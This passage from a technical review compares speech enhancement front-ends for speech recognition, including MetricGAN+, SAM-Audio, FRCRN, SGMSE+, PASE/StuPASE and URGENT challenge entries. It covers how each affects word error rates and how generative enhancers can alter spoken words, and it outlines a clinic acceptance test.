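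The 40 comparisons are far from independent because they share one enhancer and the same 500 recordings. The researchers added all the noise digitally, without reverberation, and the background and short noises never went below 10 dB. EkaCare tested its own recognizer alongside three others. That could bias the ranking, but it is hard to see how it could make denoising look harmful for the other three. Chondhekar and colleagues warn against concluding that all enhancement is harmful. They published the recordings and code, so others can repeat the test with a newer enhancer.

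### SAM-Audio and Whisper

Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, tested a more recent front-end, Meta's SAM-Audio, which extracts whichever sound a text prompt describes, in this case speech. They ran 929 clips from Bengali YouTube videos and 824 noisy English recordings through its small version, then transcribed the output with five sizes of Whisper. WER rose for every model in both languages.

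Most of these results are unusable, however, because the WER was above 100% even before denoising. On the unprocessed English recordings, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 119%, while the much smaller base model had 10.5%. Large-v3 also took more than six seconds to process each second of English audio, compared with 0.4 seconds for Bengali. This suggests a fault in the set-up, such as a wrong language setting or endless repetition. The small model had a similar problem in English, with a WER of 110%. In Bengali, every model except large-v3 started above 100%, perhaps because the smaller ones cannot transcribe the language.

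Four comparisons remain informative:

| Whisper model | Language | WER, unprocessed (%) | WER after SAM-Audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | English | 16.1 | 26.6 |
| Base | English | 10.5 | 21.7 |
| Medium | English | 18.7 | 27.4 |
| Large-v3 | Bengali | 65.8 | 77.4 |

Even the medium model's figures are somewhat doubtful, since it ran about 29 times slower than the base model and made more errors, but all four comparisons show a clear loss of 9 to 12 points. The enhanced English recordings were nevertheless closer to the clean originals. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the largest possible sample value with the average error, rose from 32.3 to 36.0 dB. Islam and colleagues left out SAM-Audio's optional step of generating several candidates and keeping the best, so SAM-Audio might do better with fuller settings or in a larger version.

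### Six enhancers before one recognizer

MetricGAN+ and SAM-Audio might just be poor choices for this purpose. Huo and colleagues compared six enhancers in front of Whisper large-v3 on the VoiceBank-DEMAND test set, which has 824 sentences in recorded everyday noise at 2.5 to 17.5 dB. They added a noisier version of each sentence at 0 to −7.5 dB.

| Input to Whisper | SI-SDR (dB) | PESQ | STOI | WER (%) |
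|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy speech | 2.4 | 1.61 | 0.87 | 6.54 |
| MossFormerGAN | 17.5 | 2.95 | 0.93 | 6.05 |
| FRCRN | 16.6 | 2.73 | 0.93 | 6.78 |
| MeanFlowSE | 17.3 | 2.43 | 0.92 | 8.30 |
| FlowSE | 16.3 | 2.65 | 0.92 | 8.83 |
| MetricGAN+ | 6.3 | 2.77 | 0.89 | 10.59 |
| Simple magnitude mask | 14.4 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 12.09 |

All six systems improved all three measures of sound, but only MossFormerGAN lowered WER. MetricGAN+ raised it by four points, even though it was trained on the training set of the same collection. EkaCare's result therefore partly reflects the choice of MetricGAN+. That model had the second-highest PESQ of the six, as one might expect from its training, but the lowest SI-SDR by 8 dB.

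MossFormerGAN and FRCRN were pretrained models from an open toolkit, while the other four enhancers were trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of an enhancer's design from that of its training data.

### Error rate at different mask strengths

Huo and colleagues then varied how strongly the mask applies, raising its magnitude A to the power α and multiplying its phase shift by γ, as described in the previous section. With γ = 0, the enhancer leaves the phase alone, and the output satisfies

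$$\log|\hat S| = \log|Y| + \alpha\log A$$

so α scales the enhancer's correction in decibels. A gain of 0.1 lowers a cell by 20 dB at full strength and by 5 dB at α = 0.25. Observation adding has a different effect on cells that the enhancer nearly deletes. An equal mix turns a gain of 0.001 into about 0.5, a cut of only 6 dB. Raising the same gain to the power of 0.25 gives 0.18, a cut of 15 dB.

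The researchers increased FRCRN's strength, α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and gave the same waveforms to two frozen recognizers. For wav2vec2, WER fell steeply from 17.13% at α = 0 and then levelled off, reaching 10.20% at α = 0.85 and 10.42% at α = 1. Whisper's WER was lowest at α = 0.25, at 5.57%, compared with 6.44% at α = 0 and 6.46% at α = 1. Comparing only α = 0 and α = 1 would show almost no effect on Whisper and miss the weaker setting, which prevents about one error in seven.

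The table gives these results and also includes results for MossFormerGAN, for a version of wav2vec2 trained for robustness, and for a second test set, WSJ. WSJ contains 800 read sentences with simulated reverberation and recorded noise at −5 to 15 dB.

| Test set | Enhancer | Recognizer | Best α | WER, α = 0 (%) | WER, best α (%) | WER, α = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBank | FRCRN | wav2vec2 | 0.85 | 17.13 | 10.20 | 10.42 |
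| VoiceBank | FRCRN | wav2vec2, robust | 0.60 | 17.20 | 11.39 | 11.60 |
| VoiceBank | FRCRN | Whisper | 0.25 | 6.44 | 5.57 | 6.46 |
| VoiceBank | MossFormerGAN | wav2vec2 | 0.60 | 17.15 | 9.43 | 9.56 |
| VoiceBank | MossFormerGAN | wav2vec2, robust | 0.60 | 17.11 | 10.55 | 10.84 |
| VoiceBank | MossFormerGAN | Whisper | 0.30 | 6.50 | 5.27 | 5.69 |
| WSJ | FRCRN | wav2vec2 | 0.70 | 56.52 | 51.61 | 51.71 |
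| WSJ | FRCRN | Whisper | 0.10 | 24.02 | 23.97 | 25.80 |

Whisper did best with a weaker mask than wav2vec2 in every pairing. On the reverberant recordings, masking barely helped Whisper at any strength and made it almost two points worse at full strength. The best values of α come from the test recordings themselves, so the gains are slightly overstated. Whisper's gain with FRCRN is about 108 words out of 12,422.

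The phase shift mostly increased recognition errors. Whisper's WER was 6.78% on FRCRN's normal output, which includes the shift, and 6.46% with the full magnitude mask alone. The shift did help wav2vec2 when MossFormerGAN's mask was at a low strength, but not near the strength that worked best for wav2vec2.

The best strength also differs between utterances. Using the reference transcripts to pick the best α for each utterance would lower WER with FRCRN from 10.20% to 7.84% for wav2vec2 and from 5.57% to 3.74% for Whisper. Part of this gain is due to chance, because the lowest of 21 slightly different results would usually beat a fixed choice even if α had no systematic effect. Nobody can choose α this way in practice, so the lower figures are the best that an automatic choice among these strengths could achieve.

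### Front-ends that lowered error

Nasretdinov, Korostik and Jukić of NVIDIA obtained much better results in *Robust Speech Recognition with Schrödinger Bridge-Based Speech Enhancement* (2025). They put a generative enhancer in front of three pre-trained recognizers and tested the combinations on LibriSpeech recordings with simulated reverberation and added noise, at signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 20 dB.

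| Recognizer | WER (%) | Deleted words (%) | Substituted words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Conformer transducer | 25.91 → 15.44 | 20.40 → 5.08 | 5.23 → 9.69 |
| Parakeet transducer, 1.1B | 20.14 → 13.01 | 15.88 → 4.71 | 3.96 → 7.73 |
| Parakeet CTC, 1.1B | 20.54 → 15.15 | 12.39 → 4.41 | 7.63 → 10.09 |

Enhancement could remove many more errors here than in EkaCare's test. The Fast Conformer's WER on clean speech was 2.07%, so noise and reverberation had added almost 24 points, about ten times what background noise had added for Whisper. The enhancer removed about half of the errors at 0 and 5 dB, 27% at 10 and 15 dB, and only 2.5% at 20 dB. A predictive enhancer with the same network design also lowered average WER, to 16.77%, but raised it at low noise levels.

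Two features of the test limit what it can show about clinical use. The researchers simulated the test recordings in the same way as the enhancer's training recordings, so the enhancer faced little distribution shift. With the enhancer, the recognizers also transcribed many words they had previously skipped, but they got some of them wrong. In a medical transcript, a plausible wrong word can be worse than a gap because a reader is less likely to notice it.

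Shen and colleagues also improved recognition, using the small enhancer and learned observation adding described in the previous section. On the real CHiME-4 recordings, WER fell from 35.03% to 26.07% for Whisper's tiny model and from 8.63% to 8.11% for its medium model. The relative reduction was 26% for the tiny model and 6% to 7% for the medium and large models.

The most recent evidence comes from real noise. In *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI*, Chou, Foley and colleagues (2026) studied five collections of speech from people lying in an MRI scanner, which makes loud, repetitive noise. They used the recognizers Whisper large-v3, Qwen3-ASR and Cohere Transcribe, two of which were released in 2026. They tested these enhancers without adapting them to scanner noise: Denoiser, a predictive model from 2020; PASE, a generative model; and RE-USE, which combines a predictive model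 with a generative correction. In *Rethinking Training Targets, Architectures and Data Quality for Universal Speech Enhancement*, Fu, Chao and colleagues (2026) trained RE-USE on about 2,500 hours of speech from the URGENT challenge, where the top predictive system had raised character accuracy from 81.3% to 88.9%.

With five collections and three recognizers, each enhancer had 15 comparisons:

| Enhancer | WER lower | WER higher | Mean change (points) | Median change (points) | Intervals that exclude zero |
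|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-USE | 11 | 4 | −1.28 | −0.23 | 3, all lower |
| PASE | 5 | 9 | −1.03 | +0.21 | 1 lower, 5 higher |
| Denoiser | 2 | 13 | +3.04 | +3.54 | 9, all higher |

RE-USE helped more often than it hurt, but the typical gain was small. About two thirds of its net improvement came from one comparison, in which Whisper's word error rate on a collection of mostly children's speech fell from 46.5% to 33.6%.

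Most of these recordings had already gone through an older kind of noise cancellation, so the enhancers were cleaning them a second time. Raw audio was also available for one speaker. Qwen3-ASR's WER was 6.29% on the raw recordings, 4.90% with RE-USE, 4.33% with the older processing, and 4.58% with both. The last three figures are too close to rank, but they show no benefit from adding RE-USE after the older processing.

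### The enhancer as a second model under distribution shift

A front-end helps if it prevents more errors than it adds. Li and colleagues kept the models the same and changed only the recordings, so their experiment shows both effects. Their enhancer, MP-SENet, was trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND. The table gives word error rate (WER) before and after full enhancement.

| Recognizer | VoiceBank-DEMAND (%) | CHiME-4, simulated (%) | CHiME-4, real (%) |
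|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 3.12 → 2.34 | 5.36 → 8.00 | 6.48 → 15.75 |
| Parakeet | 2.18 → 1.52 | 5.24 → 7.91 | 6.22 → 14.72 |
| wav2vec2 | 11.39 → 8.09 | 25.82 → 20.70 | 42.24 → 30.91 |

On recordings like those in its training data, the enhancer helped all three recognizers. On CHiME-4, it more than doubled the errors of Whisper and Parakeet in real noise but still helped wav2vec2. People often add a front-end to protect a recognizer from distribution shift, but the front-end is also a trained model and can fail for the same reason. When the noise, voices or microphones differ from those in its training data, it may remove speech or add artifacts before the audio reaches the recognizer.

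How much a front-end can help depends on how well the recognizer already handles noise. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied web audio, and Parakeet on about 120,000 hours of English, according to de Oliveira and colleagues. The version of wav2vec2 they tested was trained to transcribe on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audiobooks. It made so many errors in real noise that even a poorly matched enhancer removed more errors than it introduced. Demucs, the weaker enhancer in the same study, instead raised wav2vec2's WER on the real recordings from 42.24% to 58.99%.

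The evidence that noise in the training data causes this difference is weaker, because the recognizers also differ in size and design. Huo and colleagues tested two versions of wav2vec2 with the same design, and with FRCRN the robust version worked best with a weaker mask than the standard one. With MossFormerGAN, though, both worked best at the same strength, and the robust version made about as many errors as the standard one on the noisy recordings. Model size also matters. In Shen and colleagues' test, Whisper's tiny version gained much more than its large version, although both were trained on largely the same data.

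Comparing a recognizer before and after fine-tuning is more direct because its design stays the same. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested Whisper Turbo on speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder that affects the muscles used in speaking. Enhancement helped the original model recognize single words, but fine-tuning the model on dysarthric speech helped far more. For the most severely affected speakers, the fine-tuned model made the fewest errors without enhancement.

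These two factors explain most of the conflicting results. EkaCare tested recognizers that already coped well with moderate noise, using an enhancer trained on quite different recordings. Nasretdinov and colleagues tested severe noise, using an enhancer trained for exactly those conditions. The factors don't explain why most of the enhancers in Huo and colleagues' comparison made Whisper worse even on familiar kinds of recordings.

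### An acceptance test

A gain published for one combination of recognizer, enhancer and recordings may not apply to another. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring word error rate at several mask strengths on a small set of labelled recordings, and repeating this whenever the recognizer, the enhancer or the setting changes.

A clinic could do this by recording consultations with its usual microphones and software and having people transcribe them. The recognizer then transcribes each recording raw, partly enhanced and fully enhanced, with the same decoding settings and text normalization each time. If the enhancer's mask is not accessible, observation adding can produce the partly enhanced versions. The clinic should check the raw result first, because an implausibly high WER, like those in the SAM-Audio study, means the set-up needs fixing before any comparison. It should then choose the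 enhancement strength using half of the recordings and confirm it on the other half, with different speakers in each.

The test set must be large enough to detect a small gain. Suppose the recognizer makes 650 errors in 10,000 words of raw audio and 560 with partial enhancement, and 400 of these errors are the same. Enhancement has prevented 250 errors and added 160. If errors are independent, the difference of 90 has a standard error of about √(250 + 160), or 20, so the gain is 0.9 percentage points with a margin of 0.4 (two standard errors). With only 2,000 words and the same rates, the margin is as large as the gain, and the true gain could be close to zero. Real margins are wider because errors cluster by speaker. Chou and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole speakers to compute their intervals.

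Enhancement can also do more harm to some groups of speakers than the average suggests. In Chou and colleagues' largest collection, Cohere Transcribe's WER was 2.7 points higher for non-native English speakers than for native speakers. Processing the recordings with Denoiser widened the difference to 6.9 points. The clinic should therefore compare results by speaker group and noise level, count deletions and substitutions separately, and include some recordings with long pauses, where recognizers tend to invent text.

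The recognizer's confidence cannot replace the transcripts. When Li and colleagues ran Parakeet on CHiME-4, the raw and enhanced versions had different error rates for 1,099 utterances. For 240 of these (22%), Parakeet gave higher confidence to the version with more errors.

If the test shows no clear gain, raw audio is the better default because it avoids extra computation and the risk of new errors. The clinic should also repeat the test after operating-system updates, since these can change the noise suppression applied to a recording before it reaches any front-end.

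## Generative enhancement and changed speech content

While a masking enhancer can delete a faint consonant, a generative enhancer can replace it with a different one, because it samples a plausible clean signal instead of computing a single estimate. When noise has obscured a word, the sample may contain a different word, spoken clearly and without noise.

### How a diffusion enhancer works

A diffusion model learns to undo damage in small steps. *Speech Enhancement and Dereverberation with Diffusion-based Generative Models* (Richter, Welker and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to speech in a system called SGMSE+. The system works on the short-time Fourier transform of the recording and takes the square root of every magnitude, so that faint sounds such as "f" count for more.

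During training, the software takes clean speech s, moves it towards the noisy recording y, and adds random noise:

$$x_t = e^{-\gamma t}s + (1-e^{-\gamma t})\,y + \sigma_t z$$

Here t is the progress of the damage, from 0 for clean speech to 1 at the end, and z is Gaussian noise whose strength σ_t grows with t. The constant γ sets how fast the speech approaches the recording. If a cell has the value 0.2 in the clean speech and 0.6 in the recording, then with the published settings its average is 0.41 at the halfway point, and σ_t is 0.12. At the end the average is 0.51 and σ_t is 0.39, so the added noise covers much of the detail in the recording.

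For each training step, the software picks a random pair of clean and noisy recordings, a random t and a random z, and computes x_t. A network u receives x_t, y and t, and the loss compares its output with the added noise:

$$L = \left\lVert u(x_t, y, t) + \frac{z}{\sigma_t}\right\rVert^2$$

Because x_t is a known mixture of s, y and z, the network can recover z only by estimating s. It therefore has to learn what clean speech looks like, even though this target contains neither the clean speech nor the hum.

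After training, the network's output approximates the score, which is the direction in which x_t becomes more probable given the recording. To clean a new recording, SGMSE+ adds strong Gaussian noise to it and runs the process backwards in 30 steps of length Δ:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t + \big[\gamma(x_t-y) + g_t^2\,u(x_t,y,t)\big]\Delta + g_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,z'$$

The first term in the brackets moves the signal away from the noisy recording, and the second moves it towards more probable speech. The last term adds a little fresh noise z′, scaled by g_t, which shrinks towards the end. A correction after each step calls the network again, which makes 60 calls in total. Processing one second of audio took 1.77 seconds on the graphics card that Richter and colleagues used. Both the starting point and the steps are random, so two runs on the same recording can give different results.

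### Flow matching, adversarial training and audio tokens

Flow matching replaces the noisy path with a smooth one. As Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026), in *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, explain, the network v learns the velocity that carries a signal from the recording to the clean speech. If the path is a straight line, the velocity is constant and the loss is

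$$L = \lVert v(x_t,y,t) - (s-y)\rVert^2$$

The enhancer then follows the predicted velocity in a few steps without adding new noise. Some versions start from random noise and use the recording only as a guide, so their output still varies with the initial noise.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) needs only one pass to enhance speech. It is trained against a second network, which learns to distinguish the GAN's output from real clean speech.

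Other systems treat enhancement as a language task. An audio codec represents speech as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. A language model predicts the clean speech tokens from features of the noisy recording, and a decoder turns them back into sound. The language model chooses likely sounds much as an attention recognizer's decoder chooses likely words, and it can make the same kind of mistake. *PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a limited set of tokens discards pitch and timbre, so the voice may change even when the words do not.

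### Why the output sounds clean

All these systems aim at the distribution of clean speech given the recording, which Bayes' rule again splits in two:

$$p(s \mid y) \propto p(y \mid s)\,p(s)$$

The factor p(y | s) measures how well a candidate fits the recording, and p(s) measures how common such speech is. Noise makes p(y | s) less useful for distinguishing between candidates but does not change p(s). Every likely sample is therefore clean speech, even when the recording contains little information about the words.

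In the earlier example, the ventilation hum covered the "t" of "can't" and left odds of 2 to 1 in favour of "can". A predictive enhancer trained on squared error would output roughly the average, a "t" with a third of its normal amplitude. An ideal generative enhancer would output a full "t" a third of the time and none otherwise. With or without the "t", the generative output sounds clear, so it gives a recognizer no indication that the word was in doubt.

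Sampling also lowers accuracy. Always choosing "can" is wrong for 33% of recordings like this one. Sampling is wrong whenever the sampled word differs from the spoken one, which happens with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 44%.

If noise hides the speech completely, the model has only its prior over clean speech, p(s), to work from, so it outputs whatever the training speech usually sounds like. For SGMSE+, which was trained on excerpts of about two seconds, the output is not always language. At very low signal-to-noise ratios, Richter and colleagues heard poorly articulated "vocalizing" without meaning, and sometimes breathing or speech-like sounds where nobody had spoken. They suspect that the network treats some noise as damaged speech. The problem did not occur when they used the method only to remove reverberation, perhaps because all the energy in reverberation comes from real speech.

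Enhancement systems that use a language model can produce words that were never spoken. *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which two such systems hallucinated severely on a heavily corrupted sentence. It also notes that DNS1, a common public test set of 150 clips, consists mostly of recordings with little noise, where such errors are rare.

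### Changed words and changed voices

Rong, Hu and colleagues call a change in the spoken content a linguistic hallucination and a change in the speaker's characteristics an acoustic hallucination. If a doctor says "fifteen", an enhanced recording with "fifty" in the doctor's voice contains a linguistic hallucination, and one with "fifteen" in a stranger's voice contains an acoustic hallucination. Transcription is affected mainly by linguistic hallucinations, but acoustic ones also matter when a system has to decide whether the doctor or the patient was speaking.

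An enhancer can change a speaker's voice while keeping most of the words intact. One version of PASE, an enhancer described below, rebuilt speech from features that carry mostly phonetic information. Its WER was 7.62%, but its speaker similarity was only 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding features that describe the voice raised similarity to 0.80 and left WER almost the same, at 7.50%.

### The 2025 URGENT challenge

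The challenge organized by Saijo and colleagues is the best-known comparison of enhancers that includes both opinion scores and a check of the words. Its final test had 150 clips in each of six languages, half simulated and half real. The training data included German, English, French, Spanish and Chinese, but not Japanese. The clips contained the seven kinds of damage listed in the first section. The organizers combined fourteen measures into one ranking.

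T1, a purely predictive system, won the challenge. T13, a purely generative system that combines diffusion with a vocoder (a network that turns features into a waveform), had the best listener rating, 3.69 out of 5, and the best score on all three reference-free measures, including DNSMOS. But its character accuracy across all languages was 67.87%, lower than the 73.41% for the unprocessed audio and the 79.80% for T1. Its speaker similarity was the lowest in the challenge and lower than that of the unprocessed audio.

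These figures need care because the listeners rated only English clips. The results by language allow a fairer comparison:

| System | Listener rating, English | English (%) | German (%) | French (%) | Spanish (%) | Chinese (%) | Japanese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 2.13 | 70.3 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 80.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 |
| T1, predictive | 3.24 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 75.8 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
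| T2, hybrid | 3.32 | 73.6 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| T3, hybrid | 3.44 | 74.4 | 79.9 | 74.5 | 85.9 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| T13, generative | 3.69 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 80.9 | 20.1 | 36.8 |

The percentages are character accuracies. In English, T13, the listeners' favourite, scored 2.3 points lower than the unprocessed audio, a difference that could be chance with 150 clips. Across the four systems, those with higher English listener ratings had lower overall character accuracy, except that T3 beat T2 on both.

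T13 halved the accuracy in Japanese. Saijo and colleagues report that its output sometimes resembled English or another European language, both in loud noise and where it filled gaps from lost packets. They attribute this to the absence of Japanese from the training data, but accuracy fell even further in Chinese, which the data included. Most of the data was in European languages, so a language with a small share of the training data may fare nearly as badly as one with none.

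The overall figure of 67.87% understates the damage, since weighting each language equally gives 58.1%. The published average presumably pools all characters, so Chinese and Japanese count for less because their sentences have fewer characters. T13 is only one system, and its failure does not prove that every diffusion model would fail this badly.

The two hybrids, which combine predictive and generative training or models, did much better than T13, but both lowered accuracy in Japanese. Even T1 improved Japanese accuracy by only 0.6 points.

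### What generation can restore

A mask multiplies the input by a gain, so it cannot restore a lost packet, which is a stretch of zeros, or the frequencies above 4,000 Hz that a telephone line removes. An enhancer has to create these parts of the signal. A generative enhancer can give them natural detail, while a predictive one tends towards a blurred average. Many of the leading hybrids in the 2025 challenge added an adversarial loss, which Saijo and colleagues credit with helping against these kinds of damage. But T1 won without any generative component, so generation is not strictly necessary, because predictive networks can also create missing signal if they are not limited to masking.

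Filling in missing audio can make speech sound better without recovering much of the wording. In 2022, Microsoft ran a challenge on filling the gaps that lost packets leave. Listeners rated recordings relative to the clean original, which counts as 0. Recordings with silent gaps scored −1.23 and had a word accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.97 for the clean speech. The winning entry, from Kuaishou, raised the rating to −0.55 but word accuracy only to 0.88. An entry from UCAS sounded better than silence (−1.04) but lowered word accuracy to 0.83. All the entries had to estimate the missing sound, though they were not necessarily generative.

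Generative enhancers may also handle distribution shift better. Richter and colleagues trained SGMSE+ and two predictive enhancers on one collection and tested them on another. SGMSE+'s score on POLQA, which predicts a listener's rating, was 3.73 when the collections matched and 3.43 when they differed. MetricGAN+ fell from 3.52 to 2.47 and Conv-TasNet from 3.65 to 3.13. Ten listeners also rated SGMSE+ highest on average, although they heard only twelve examples. This test measured sound quality, and the T13 results are a reason not to assume that the words are preserved equally well.

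The strongest evidence that generation can help recognition in heavy noise comes from Shetu and colleagues. They trained several generative enhancers on about 1,000 hours of very noisy speech and transcribed the output with the base version of Whisper:

| Input to Whisper | WER at −7 to −4 dB (%) | WER at −3 to 0 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy speech | 89 | 39 |
| DisCoGAN (GAN) | 39 | 26 |
| NCSN++ (GAN) | 42 | 26 |
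| NoCoGAN (GAN) | 43 | 31 |
| BBED (diffusion) | 43 | 39 |
| FlowSE (flow matching) | 46 | 39 |
| GALDSE (diffusion) | 62 | 32 |

At the lower signal-to-noise ratios, every system prevented many errors. At −3 to 0 dB, the GANs still helped, but BBED and FlowSE did not change the error rate, even though the paper describes all methods as consistent improvements. Below −7 dB, the results became much worse, and the researchers found spectral content in the output that was not in the clean speech.

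The base version of Whisper is small, and the previous section showed that weak recognizers gain most from enhancement. The enhancers were also trained on the range of noise levels used in the test. The comparison includes no predictive enhancer, so it does not show that generation caused the gain. A lower WER can also hide a change in the kind of error, such as the shift from deleted to substituted words that Nasretdinov and colleagues found.

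### Anchoring the output to phonetic features

Richter and colleagues suggested that a generative enhancer would invent less speech content if it also received information about which phonemes are present. PASE (Phonologically Anchored Speech Enhancer) follows this idea by starting from WavLM, a model trained to predict hidden stretches of speech from the sound around them. This training encodes some information in WavLM about which speech sounds tend to follow each other.

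The researchers made two copies of WavLM. One copy, f₀, stays frozen and processes the clean speech. The other, f, processes the noisy version and learns to produce the same features in its final layer:

$$L = \lVert f(y) - f_0(s)\rVert^2$$

A vocoder then builds the waveform from the final layer's features, which describe the speech sounds, and the first layer's features, which describe the voice.

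*StuPASE* (Rong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends PASE by retraining it on dry speech, because the original training targets contained simulated early echoes. It also replaces the vocoder with a flow-matching network, which takes the cleaned phonetic features and the noisy spectrogram as input and runs for eight steps, starting from random noise.

Each paper compares its system with others on 1,000 simulated recordings. The StuPASE test has stronger reverberation and used Whisper large-v3 as the recognizer, while the PASE test used OWSM.

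| System | UTMOS, PASE test | WER, PASE test (%) | UTMOS, StuPASE test | WER, StuPASE test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 3.26 | 2.60 | 4.28 | 3.14 |
| Noisy speech | 1.44 | 14.35 | 1.42 | 14.74 |
| PASE | 3.09 | 7.49 | 2.44 | 13.95 |
| StuPASE | – | – | 4.08 | 11.57 |
| TF-GridNet, predictive | 2.62 | 9.93 | 2.22 | 13.46 |
| SenSE, flow matching with a language model | – | – | 3.88 | 12.73 |
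| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 4.09 | 21.32 | 3.85 | 25.97 |
| FlowSE, flow matching | 1.74 | 30.13 | 3.50 | 27.84 |
| LLaSE-G1, audio tokens | 3.17 | 36.58 | – | – |
| StoRM, predictive model plus diffusion | 2.55 | 45.94 | – | – |

PASE nearly halved the error rate in its own test, but the comparison favours it because the researchers generated the test recordings in the same way as PASE's training recordings, while most competitors were public versions trained on other data. In the harder test, PASE prevented only about one error in twenty. On the MRI recordings in the previous section, it raised WER more often than it lowered it. Its advantage seems to depend heavily on the conditions.

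StuPASE lowered WER from 14.74% to 11.57%, removing about a quarter of the errors that noise and reverberation had added. This is a modest gain over the predictive TF-GridNet, and it too comes from the developers' own test. Hundreds of native English speakers gave StuPASE an average of 4.19 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.59 for SenSE, the next best.

Enhancement can make speech sound better and still increase word errors. The public version of FlowSE had been trained on little data, so StuPASE tested a retrained version. Its UTMOS score was twice as high as in the earlier test, but its word error rate (WER) was still almost double that of the noisy speech. Adobe's publicly available tool for cleaning up podcasts also raised WER in both tests, although its UTMOS scores were close to or above those of clean speech. An interview cleaned up with this tool may sound much better but produce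 a worse transcript.

The most direct evidence for anchoring comes from versions of StuPASE with different phonetic input, tested on the reverberant half of DNS1. These clips have no reference transcripts, so the researchers compared Whisper's transcripts of the enhanced speech with its transcripts of the clean speech.

| Version | UTMOS | Difference from clean transcript (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed recording | 1.30 | 10.23 |
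| No phonetic features | 3.25 | 36.36 |
| Features from the original WavLM | 3.75 | 19.79 |
| Cleaned features | 4.01 | 7.89 |

All three versions sound far better than the recording, but only the one with cleaned features preserves the words better. The choice of generator had much less effect on the words. PASE retrained on dry speech reached 8.01% with its original vocoder, and flow matching lowered this only to 7.89%. Flow matching also raised UTMOS from 3.23 to 4.01 but reduced speaker similarity from 0.80 to 0.74.

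Anchoring still involves guessing, because the cleaned features come from a model that fills in missing sounds from context. An ambiguous "can't" can therefore become "can" before the generator starts. The quality of these guesses depends on the size and training of WavLM. In PASE's test, the large version gave a WER of 7.62%, and the same network without pretraining gave 38.62%. A smaller version pretrained on 960 hours of speech gave 15.49%, slightly worse than no enhancement.

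### Hybrid systems

A hybrid enhancer is meant to combine faithful detail from a predictive model with missing detail restored by a generative one. StoRM runs a predictive model first and uses its output to guide a diffusion model. *Regularized Schrödinger Bridge via Distortion-Perception Perturbation for High-Fidelity Speech Enhancement* (2025) credits this design with fewer artifacts than SGMSE+. But StoRM had the highest WER of all the systems in PASE's test. The order of the two models matters because if the predictive model has already deleted a consonant, the diffusion model can only generate a plausible replacement. The test conditions were also new to StoRM, which may have contributed to its high WER.

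*ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition of the competition, which tested 23 enhancement entries on 840 recordings, including some in five languages absent from the training data. Many of the best systems were hybrids that ran a predictive and a generative model side by side or in stages. The organizers selected six finalists using objective measures, including character accuracy, and then ranked them by listeners' ratings. The highest-ranked entries therefore did not necessarily preserve the words best.

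The entry in third place came from Alibaba. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Discriminative and Generative System for Universal Speech Enhancement*, combine the two outputs with a mask M that has one weight for every cell:

$$\hat S = M\,\hat S_{\text{pred}} + (1-M)\,\hat S_{\text{gen}}$$

If the generative branch adds a false burst in a cell where the predictive branch has nothing, a weight of 0.5 lets half of the burst's amplitude through. The design of the generative branch also limits the false sounds it can add. Its language model predicts tokens of clean speech, but instead of turning them into sound, the system uses the model's internal features to estimate a mask for the noisy recording. This ties the output to what the microphone picked up.

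On the challenge's open test set, character accuracy was 79.28% for the noisy speech, 84.65% for the generative branch, 86.37% for the predictive branch and 86.83% for the two branches combined. Adding the generative branch to the predictive one therefore raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It improved sound quality more, raising the predicted rating (NISQA) from 2.97 to 3.26. For someone who only needs a transcript, the gain in accuracy hardly justifies the extra computation.

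GAP-URGENet, by Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), came first in the objective stage. Its generative branch extends PASE to other kinds of damage. When this branch detects a lost packet, it masks the gap so that WavLM can predict the missing speech from the surrounding audio, as it did in its original training. A predictive branch runs in parallel, and a third network merges the two outputs.

The developers report phoneme similarity instead of word errors. This measure compares the phonemes a recognizer detects in the output with those it detects in the clean speech. It was 0.58 for the noisy recordings, 0.81 for the predictive branch, 0.87 for the generative branch and 0.89 for the full system. The generative branch preserved phonemes better than the predictive one, the reverse of Alibaba's result for characters.

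However, phoneme similarity can improve even when word errors increase. In PASE's test, StoRM, FlowSE, LLaSE-G1 and Adobe's product all raised it above the 0.63 of the noisy speech, but they also raised WER. Noise apparently affects the phoneme recognizer more than a modern speech recognizer, so removing noise can raise phoneme similarity even if the speech recognizer could have handled that noise. GAP-URGENet's gain is much larger than most of theirs and similar to that of PASE, which reached 0.93 and lowered WER. GAP-URGENet therefore probably lowers WER too, but the published figures do not include it.

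## Quality scores and confidence values that miss errors

A clinic that enhances its recordings rarely has correct transcripts to check the results against. It could instead compute a reference-free quality score, run a second recognizer on the enhanced audio, or rely on the confidence that the recognizer assigns to its own words. All three checks can give good results even when the transcribed words are wrong.

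### Better scores and fewer understood words

In the listening experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, 20 people transcribed speech from 30 English recordings in EARS-WHAM, a test set that mixes clean speech with recorded noise. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from −2.5 to 10 dB. Each person transcribed three recordings from each of seven conditions: clean, noisy, and processed by one of five enhancers. The recordings lasted 11 seconds on average and contained several loosely related sentences, so the topic was little help in guessing a missing word.

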